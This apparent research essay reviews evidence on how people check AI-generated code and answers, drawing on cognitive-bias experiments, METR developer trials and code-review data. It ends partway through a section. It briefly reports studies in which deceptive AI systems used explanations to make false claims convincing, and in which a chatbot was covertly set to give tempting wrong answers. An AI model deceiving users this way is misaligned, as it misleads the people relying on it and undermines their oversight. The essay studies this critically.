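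Suppose a proof states without explanation that the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. A checker can prove this by writing the odd number as 2*k* + 1. Its square is 4*k*(*k* + 1) + 1. One of *k* and *k* + 1 must be even, so 4*k*(*k* + 1) is a multiple of 8, and the remainder is 1.

She can also try a few cases. The squares of 3, 5 and 7 are 9, 25 and 49, each 1 more than a multiple of 8. This takes seconds and would expose many false claims, but it doesn't prove that a claim is true. A mathematician who knows the subject well may recognise the fact and do neither.

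A checker who proves a missing step herself repeats some of the author's work, but she doesn't have to find out how the author thought of the step or what the author tried first. Any valid reason to believe the step is enough, because a step in a proof is either justified or not, whatever the author's motives. By contrast, whether the analyst was right to start the clock at the warehouse depends on what the report is for.

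The mathematicians also checked proofs differently depending on the branch of mathematics and on whether the author was a student or another mathematician. Anyone who checked every line would presumably give Mercier and Sperber's scoundrel the same verdict as an honest author, but a reader who trusts the author may not check every line. A reader may take a gap in an established mathematician's proof to be a routine step left out, but see the same gap in a student's proof as a failure to understand. This trust saves time, but it also makes a respected author's errors more likely to be missed.

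Weber studied how mathematicians check proofs. He did not set out to measure how much longer they would have needed to prove the theorems themselves, or how their effort in the two tasks compared. With eight participants and short arguments, the study also can't establish how often mathematicians use examples to check proofs or how many errors they miss by doing so. But it shows that expert checkers can switch between rebuilding a step, testing it and accepting it, so the work of checking a proof depends heavily on how many steps they decide to rebuild.

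## Experiments on why checking looks easier than it is

A programmer who doesn't understand a piece of code will usually fail when she tries to change it, a barrier Spinellis calls a "control gate". A reviewer faces no such barrier, so she can approve code she doesn't understand and get no sign that her check has failed. She has to judge her own understanding as well as the code, and may misjudge both.

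If Spinellis is right, reviewers get little chance to learn how much work a proper check takes. Someone who stops writing a script too early finds that it is broken and so learns how long writing takes, but a reviewer can stop too early, approve the script and remember a quick review. If a fault turns up three months later, she will probably count the hours spent on it as repair rather than checking. Her experience may mislead her further if, like most people, she mainly delegates work that is easy to check.

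Writing code ensures understanding less reliably than Spinellis suggests, since a programmer can copy a fragment that works without knowing why. A reviewer can also read a colleague's code without understanding it, but the colleague had to write it, so at least one person probably understood it. With AI-generated code, there may be nobody who did.

Spinellis supports his argument with several findings from psychology but doesn't test them on reviewers. Some of them fit the argument better than others.

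### Mistaking what a thing does for how it works

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil reported that people think they understand everyday mechanisms better than they do, which they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

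Participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This pattern fits Spinellis's argument. A person who isn't sure of a country's capital finds out whether she knows it as soon as she tries to name it, but she can believe for years that she understands a zipper without having to explain one. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, later studied the illusion in children from kindergarten to fourth grade.

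One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Because the same words cover both kinds of understanding, people may answer the easier question when they rate their understanding. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the delivery script reports the average delivery time may feel that she understands it before she has found out what it does with cancelled orders.

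Trying to explain the code may reveal a gap in a reviewer's understanding when she gets stuck, but it could also make her more cautious without showing her where to look. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that people also lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. Some of the fall in ratings may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

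### Contradictions that readers missed

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) came closer to studying checking than the zipper ratings did, because they asked readers to look for errors. They gave 94 psychology students short texts on subjects such as the Black Death and told them to find any contradictions. Each student read three texts at their own pace, two with a contradiction and one without, and then rated how well they had understood each text on a scale from 1 to 4.

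Each text ended with two consecutive sentences that contradicted each other. In one text, the first sentence described frequent swings in voters' preferences, and the second explained "this stability" in their opinions. The researchers varied whether the students read only the final paragraph or two introductory paragraphs as well. They also varied whether the last sentence referred to the contradictory claim as something the reader already knew, as "this stability" does, or presented it as a new conclusion.

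| Length of text | Contradictory claim worded as | Missed the contradiction | Missed it but rated understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | already known | 5 of 47 | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | new | 15 of 47 | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | already known | 17 of 47 | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | new | 29 of 47 | 24 of 47 (51%) |

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers compare a claim with the earlier text when its wording marks it as something they have already read, but simply add a new claim to what they know. With introductory paragraphs, readers have more ideas to connect the last sentence to, so they are less likely to connect it to the sentence it contradicts. If this is right, errors are harder to find in a longer report, even when all the evidence of an error is in two neighbouring sentences.

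Students who felt they had understood the text were somewhat more likely to have found the contradiction, but their ratings were not a reliable guide. Across the four conditions, students gave a high rating 142 times and had missed the contradiction in 45 of those cases (32%). When they gave a low rating, they had missed it 46% of the time.

These students did try to check, so a failure to look doesn't explain the result. However, they rated their understanding of the text, not their confidence that they had found every contradiction. A student could reasonably rate her understanding of a text about voters as a 3 and still suspect that she had missed a contradiction. Nobody asked the students how long they expected the search to take.

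### Ease of reading

People cannot directly measure how well they understand something. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes growing evidence that the feeling of understanding is often an inference. People may infer it from *fluency*, the ease with which they read or process a text, among other things. Spinellis gives the example of a reviewer who thinks that because a change feels easy, she will probably understand it.

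This inference is often sound, because clear code is usually easier to understand than muddled code. It fails when code is clear but wrong, and Spinellis argues that AI systems produce such code more often than people do. Human programmers err for reasons such as tiredness, overload and a misread specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. A language model builds its code from likely continuations, so its faults tend to look like ordinary code. This is plausible, but Spinellis doesn't compare how many human and AI faults reviewers find.

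*In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment*, a personal essay, describes how readers who rely on fluency may approve a text once they find that it flows and notice no obvious contradiction. The essay calls this "familiarity detection". The reader follows someone else's reasoning and checks only whether it is smooth, so she may never ask whether the conclusion is right.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) offers some indirect support. In its experiment, participants saw an AI system's verdicts on whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, and some also saw a reason for each verdict. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in false claims.

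An explanation gives readers both more fluent text and a reason to believe the claim, so this design can't show how much of the effect comes from fluency alone. A stricter test would keep the claim and the reasons the same and change only how easy they are to read. Even if that test showed that readers believe fluent text too readily, they might still expect a thorough check to take a long time.

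### Answers that seem obvious afterwards

A checker usually sees the answer before she has thought about the question. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes how this changes people's judgment. Participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened.

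Every outcome seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened. Among English-speaking participants, those who had only the description gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across 24 such comparisons, the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Three of the four groups in each comparison had read a false ending, so even a wrong answer can seem more likely to people who believe it.

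Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. People who read that the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. People who read that the Gurkas had won gave it slightly less weight than those who were not told the ending.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The average increase was still 9.2 points, and it was 8.7 when another group tried to guess how people without that knowledge had answered. Neither group could answer like someone who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff suggests that people may work backwards from the outcome to explain it and overlook other ways things could have gone, just as someone who solves a maze backwards misses the wrong turns.

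Later tests of the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful study repeated the second experiment and found a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Because of the failures, it is uncertain how large the effect would be in any new setting.

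If hindsight affects checkers, it should make the choices behind a piece of work harder to see. Once the manager has read that deliveries take 3.4 days from the warehouse, measuring from the warehouse may seem the only natural choice, so she doesn't question it. A checker who sees no choices would underestimate how much she has to learn, which *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats as a form of overconfidence.

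But hindsight could also make producing look easier. If the finished script seems obvious, the manager may think she could have written it in ten minutes. She would then underestimate both tasks, and we can't predict from the bias alone which one she would think was harder.

### Whether the least skilled misjudge themselves most

Spinellis also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their ability. The usual explanation is that judging how well they have done the task takes the same skill as doing it. He concludes that junior programmers are at greater risk of accepting faulty AI-generated code.

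*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the effect to regression to the mean, though researchers dispute how much. Test scores depend partly on luck, and many of the people with the lowest scores had bad luck. They have no reason to include that bad luck when they estimate their own ability, so their estimates will be higher than their scores even if they judge their ability accurately. For the same reason, the people with the highest scores will appear to underestimate themselves.

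Comparing people's estimates of their rank with their actual rank can mislead. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and everybody guesses they beat 60% of the other participants. People in the bottom quarter actually beat 12.5% on average, so they overestimate themselves by 47.5 points. People in the top quarter beat 87.5% and underestimate themselves by 27.5 points. A chart would seem to show that the least skilled lack insight into their own performance, although everyone in the example lacks it equally.

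The objection weakens the claim that junior reviewers are especially bad at noticing their own limits, though they may still miss more faults because they know less. One older study points the other way. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had students with different amounts of training in physics or music theory read 16 texts and say how confident they were that they could judge inferences from each. The more expertise students had in a subject, the less closely their confidence matched their results in it. Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) re-examined that finding almost twenty years later in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*. The original finding is a reason not to assume that senior reviewers judge their own understanding well, but it is weak evidence that they judge it worse than juniors do.

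### What polish used to show

Readers once had a better reason to trust polished work. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) explains why with signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to study how behaviour that requires a sacrifice can reveal something an observer can't see. An action reveals what kind of person took it if the sacrifice is worthwhile for one kind of person but not for another.

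Suppose a polished report is worth ten hours of work to its author. An analyst who understands the data needs six hours to write one, while an analyst who doesn't would need fourteen for one that looks as good. Only the first has a reason to write it, so a reader can infer from the polish that the author understands the data. If an AI system reduces the time to one hour for both, both will submit polished reports, and readers can no longer use polish to tell them apart.

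A smaller reduction can also break the signal. If AI halves the times to three and seven hours, both analysts gain from a benefit worth ten hours, so the finish no longer distinguishes them. It would do so only if the benefit were worth between three and seven hours. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that the signal can keep some of its power if the effort required still differs, but that requiring less effort limits the benefits the signal can support.

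They support the theory with experiments by Glikson and Asscher, in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar did not have this effect, presumably because the apology still seemed to have taken almost as much thought.

A polished report used to suggest that somebody had spent hours with the material. Diligent analysts can be wrong, so polish never proved that a report was correct, but readers could reasonably use it to decide how much to check. Anyone who still reads polish this way will check AI-generated work too little. That last claim is an inference from the theory, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo apply to relationships between people rather than to reviewing.

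The theory also helps explain why a finished document is harder to check than a person. Someone can show that she knows a subject by answering questions that would be hard to answer otherwise. The manager could ask the analyst why the clock starts at the warehouse and follow up on his reply. Wojtowicz and DeDeo quote the cryptographers who first studied such exchanges, who pointed out that a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance. AI weakens this test too if the analyst can get plausible answers from a chatbot without understanding the script.

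### Following a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people do when a wrong answer from an AI system looks right. Their three experiments used seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. A question of this type might say that a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people think the pen costs $1, but then the notebook would cost $11 and the total would be $12. The correct answer is 50 cents.

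In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

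The second figure exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people. Participants without it got only 45.8% of the questions right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway, perhaps the same one. The fairer measure is the drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points, from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% on the questions it would get wrong. Participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of those questions. If an unopened chat made no difference, consulting the chatbot when it was wrong turned a correct answer into a mistake in about 27 of every 100 cases.

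When the chatbot was right, participants' accuracy rose to 71.0%. When it was right half the time, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, slightly more than people without it. Their average confidence rose much further, from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, and did not fall reliably when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. This is the missing signal that Spinellis describes, though on puzzles rather than code. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect that appears even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

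Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI system's answer *cognitive surrender*. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. The researchers count every followed answer as surrender, but the 73.2% also includes some people who worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer themselves and saw that the chatbot agreed.

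In the combined data, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it fell by 63% with each increase of one standard deviation in fluid intelligence. For each such increase, the odds fell by 54% for need for cognition (how much people enjoy demanding thought) and more than quadrupled for trust in AI. In the second experiment alone, neither intelligence nor need for cognition reliably predicted following the chatbot. People who reason well may resist wrong answers because they can solve the puzzle rather than because they are more willing to check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that AI assistants more easily persuaded people who dislike demanding thought.

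### Skipping a check and finding it hard

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less independent checking than it needs. It can lead a reviewer to accept a bad suggestion, such as a routine that duplicates one the program already has (an error of commission), or to overlook a problem, such as a missing test, because the machine did not deal with it (an error of omission). Shaw and Nave use the broader term *cognitive surrender* for cases where people stop reasoning for themselves and treat the machine's answer as their own.

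Neither term describes how hard the check would have been. Anyone who added the prices of the notebook and the pen would have seen in seconds that $1 was wrong. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants probably never tried to check, and their third experiment supports this. When participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right, they rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Because they received both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't show whether they worked harder or learned to distrust the chatbot. Participants who consulted the chatbot still followed most of its wrong answers, but a large share of the errors was avoidable.

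Glenberg's students, by contrast, knew there might be contradictions and searched for them, but most failed to find them in the hardest condition. Paying them might have helped some, but effort alone would not necessarily have led them to connect the right two sentences. Automation researchers call the difficulty of confirming a machine's suggestion *verification complexity*, a term that *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment* takes from a review by Lyell and Coiera. It depends on the number of steps, the expertise they require and how much the checker has to hold in mind.

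People can also skip a check because they know it would be hard. A reviewer with 2,000 lines of code to check on a Friday afternoon may approve them because she expects a proper review to take all weekend. If she accepts the code because a machine wrote it and the tests passed, she shows automation bias, but she hasn't underestimated how much work a proper review would take. Evidence that people check too little therefore doesn't by itself show that they think checking is easy.

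### From overrated understanding to underestimated time

The experiments described here measured how well people thought they understood something, how likely an outcome seemed, or how confident they were in an answer. None asked participants to predict how long a check would take and then timed it. Developers have misjudged how much AI tools affect their speed, but their forecasts covered whole tasks, not just the checking.

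People who overrate their understanding of a piece of work may well underestimate how long it will take to check. A reviewer who thinks she understands a script after one reading will probably plan for one reading. If she also stops there, her estimate will match the time she spends, even if she misses many faults. Suppose she predicts 20 minutes, feels satisfied after 20 minutes and approves the script, having found four of its ten faults. If she would have needed 45 minutes to find nine, her estimate was less than half the time required for a check of that standard.

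A direct test would therefore have to define in advance what counts as a finished check. Researchers could plant faults in a script, ask reviewers to predict how long they would need to find nine out of ten faults, and time the reviewers until they did. The reviewers would also have to predict how long they would take to write a similar script, and then write it. Both predictions matter because people who underestimate both tasks by half are poor at planning but may still be right about which one takes longer.

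## Measurements and surveys of people checking AI work

Code review leaves better records than most kinds of checking. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge it into a project's shared code, and the review software stores the time of every comment and approval. Researchers can see from these records when a reviewer acted, but not how hard she thought or what she missed.

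Reviewers struggled to understand other people's code long before AI wrote any, so some of their complaints about AI-generated code are not new. In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft and concluded that understanding the change was the main difficulty. Programmers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected and did more to spread knowledge of the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes other research linking missing information about a change to confusion, delays and extra effort.

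### A trial that timed whole jobs

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether AI was allowed for that job. The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working times. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025, which are now several generations old.

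The programmers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

The programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they had a good idea of which jobs would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after weeks of using the tools. They may have underestimated how long checking takes, but the forecasts also covered prompting, waiting and repair, so the mistake could have come from any of these.

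Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had found the opposite effect in an earlier trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* They gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI reduced their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. METR's programmers were working on code they knew very well, and there was moderate evidence that AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they had most experience with. This fits the earlier prediction that experts have the least to gain from delegating.

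### How much of the slowdown was checking

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how the programmers spent their time. In 44 jobs where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

On a 119-minute job, the 9% of time spent on checking and repair is just under 11 minutes. By this rough accounting, it could explain a little over half of the 19 extra minutes the job took with AI, leaving about 8 minutes unexplained.

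The true share could be higher or lower. The 9% includes repairs, which are not checking, but it may also leave out some checking. Running the AI's code to see whether it worked may have been counted as testing, and looking up how the surrounding code behaved may have been counted as searching for information. The 9% also comes from a subset of the jobs, while the 19% comes from all of them. The programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code when they had AI, so some of the checking replaced other work instead of adding to it.

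The 9% also doesn't show whether checking a piece of code took longer than writing it, because the researchers did not measure how long the programmers would have taken to write the code they reviewed. If a programmer spent those 11 minutes checking code she could have written in eight, checking was slower than writing, even though it was only a small part of the job. If the code would have taken her 30 minutes to write, checking was much faster.

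The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code himself.

Feng and Liu expected delegation to save time but leave the reviewer more tired. The trial hints that at least some programmers may have experienced the opposite, working more slowly but with less strain. Some said that working with AI felt like less effort, although another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Nobody measured mental effort directly, and less strain may have meant less careful checking, since one programmer said he "didn't really think about some of the problems."

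### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion times by an estimated 18% among the returning programmers and 4% among the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

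METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. The programmers and tasks missing from the trial are likely to be those that gain most from AI, so METR thinks AI probably saves more time than its estimates suggest.

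*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, estimates the overall saving at 6%, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

By late 2025, the slowdown may have disappeared, leaving nothing for checking to explain. The follow-up does not break down how the programmers spent their time. If they did get faster, they may have checked more quickly, checked less, or had less AI work to repair.

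Timing work has also become harder. Some programmers now start an AI agent on one job and work on another while they wait, so they can't easily say how long either took. Anyone who tries to time checking will have the same problem. METR is considering several new study designs, including one that gives everyone a fixed task. That design would be the easiest to adapt to study checking, since half the participants could write a script while the other half checked a finished version.

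Surveys avoid these practical problems, but METR's experience is a reason to distrust their results. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group it examined, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

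### A company that doubled its output

Someone who saves time by delegating may create more work for a colleague. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

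The company roughly met its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They call the company a near-ideal setting because it encouraged AI use and did not limit spending on it.

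There were also more developers, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, which left each with about twice as many pull requests. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers, which went from reviewing about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

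The total amount of human checking increased even though the percentage of pull requests with human comments fell. If these percentages cover roughly the same period as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests before, of which about 39 received a human comment, there were 310 afterwards, of which about 65 did. The number without a human comment rose from 61 to 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. A reviewer can silently approve a change after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, but the typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers are unlikely to have read everything as closely as before.

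He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. That time includes waiting, such as a night between a reviewer's question and the reply, as well as work. The delay is therefore consistent with harder checking, but also with slower replies or a longer queue.

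The number of review rounds is no clearer a measure of effort, because a round can be one question or a complete rereading. At this company, AI-authored changes went through about as many rounds as others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

Many changes in public projects get no independent human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from some very active contributors rather than a general tendency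 to review AI code less. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people had produced together with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, pull requests from developers with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members, while the opposite was true for purely human work.

### What a flat revert rate can show

If reviewers at He and colleagues' company were checking less carefully, more faults should have reached users. The clearest sign would be a rise in reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, but reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but accept that they can't rule out slower damage.

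A team can only revert a fault that it has noticed. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. At first, reviewers stop 30 of them, and the team later finds and reverts 10 of the 20 that get through. Then reviewers become busier and stop only 10, and the team finds and reverts 10 of the 40 that get through. The number of reverts is the same, but 30 faults now remain in the code instead of 10.

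The flat rate is decent evidence that there was no surge of obvious failures. If reviewers had become worse at stopping faults, the rate would have stayed flat only if the team had become worse at noticing them to the same degree, which would be quite a coincidence. The flat rate is much weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear, such as a security hole or code that nobody can safely change.

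Developers may also repair a fault instead of reverting the change, especially if an AI system can write the repair in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, each developer was making 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same set of code. This is reassuring, but the test would miss a repair by a colleague and doesn't show whether a fix changed the same files.

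Even if quality did hold up, human review may not be the reason. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Or human review may never have stopped many serious faults, which would fit Bacchelli and Bird's finding that it dealt with defects less than expected. In that case, the company could have cut back on careful reading without visibly affecting reverts, but a steady revert rate would not show that the remaining checks were adequate. Planting known faults in a sample of changes, as Panko did with spreadsheets, would test those checks more directly.

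### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked each of them matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. For verifying complicated logic, they selected an average of 3.03 strategies for human work and 2.90 for AI work, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = .155). However, the kinds of check they reported for AI code differed from those they reported for human code.

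| Reported practice | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the author's reasoning, or the AI output if tests pass | 52.6% | 15.0% |
| Ask for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some or all of the logic | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

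Using the same number of strategies does not necessarily take the same amount of work. A reviewer can ask a colleague a question in a minute, but rewriting a routine may take an hour. The reviewers who selected rewriting had resorted to doing part of the task themselves. The survey did not measure how long the strategies took. Respondents did rank activities by the time they spend on them, and running the code moved up the ranking for AI work, but a ranking can change without any change in the total time.

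Of the 225 people who answered an open question about approving AI-written changes, 70.2% described it as harder than approving human ones. But the question asked what made it more difficult, which invited that answer. Among those who found it harder, 40.5% mentioned missing project context, such as undocumented constraints that the AI system didn't know about, and 29.7% mentioned unclear intent. One person in the second group explained that when something looks wrong in AI code, there is no author's intention to appeal to, so he has to reconstruct the reasoning himself. These people were comparing the approval of AI changes with the approval of human ones, so their answers don't show whether checking is harder than writing.

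Reviewers' behavior may also differ from what they report. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in the survey paper, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as written by AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In an older study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when they believed the changes came from a machine. These results give little evidence that reviewers apply a stricter standard to AI work. The survey's volunteers may also have had strong views on the subject, and its questions could not reveal which errors they had missed.

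Many reviewers now use AI to help them check code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. But 89% also checked whether AI-written comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which means verifying the comments as well as the code. The paper found no sign that AI review had solved the problem of too many pull requests.

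### Being answerable for the result

Checking can also burden people in ways that time measurements don't show. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI tools. Several connected checking with being responsible for the outcome. One reviewed AI output line by line because he would have to answer for it. Another said the work would go much faster if developers weren't responsible for the code.

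One developer had to make a phone app receive notifications on both Android and iPhone, and did not know how. He planned to have Claude analyse the problem and propose solutions, which removed the stress of working it out himself. Then he worried about whether the result would work and whether he could vouch for it. He said AI "eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong."

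His case complicates the claim that checking is harder than producing. On his own, he would have had to learn two unfamiliar systems, so he probably saved a lot of effort even if he checked the result carefully. But his unfamiliarity with those systems also made the code hard to judge. He might feel less tired but more worried, and a study with questions only about "mental load" could confuse the two.

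Some of the strain probably came from management rather than from checking. The company graded employees on how far they had adopted AI, and some feared losing their jobs. The interviewers also asked directly about concerns and coping, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of burden exist than of how common or heavy they are. Twelve participants later commented on a report of the findings and generally recognised their own experience in it.

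Outside software, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for questions from their own work, such as finding literature or understanding a paper. Each participant worked for about 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then was interviewed. The participants did not know beforehand that the study was about verification, so being watched was less likely to make them check more than usual.

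The researchers had trouble finding out where an answer came from, and the answers did not always agree with the sources they cited. Some of ChatGPT's answers had no references, while others came with links or a list of references. A reference is a weak kind of certificate because it tells the reader where to look, but she still has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim. If there is no reference, she has to search for the evidence herself, which may be the work she hoped to avoid. Gemini had a function for double-checking its answers, but none of the participants who used Gemini tried it.

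Most participants used versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o, which has since been replaced by newer models whose faults may be different. The study describes how people check AI answers, but it did not have them answer similar questions without AI, so it can't show whether using AI saved them time. A researcher who spends ten minutes tracing a chatbot's claim to its source may have lost time if she could have found the paper herself in five minutes, or saved hours if she would not have thought of the right search term.

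## Trials that give the checker more to work with

If much of the work of checking is rebuilding the producer's reasons, then supplying those reasons should make checking quicker, more accurate or both. Researchers have tried giving people a machine's answer along with an explanation, links to its sources, or a list of possible faults. In other trials, people got no extra material but had to commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's.

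Most of these researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of a machine's wrong answers that people accept. Overreliance can fall because people check better or because they have become suspicious of all the machine's answers. A fall is therefore an improvement only if people still accept its right answers.

### Explanations that a person can test

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. The route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

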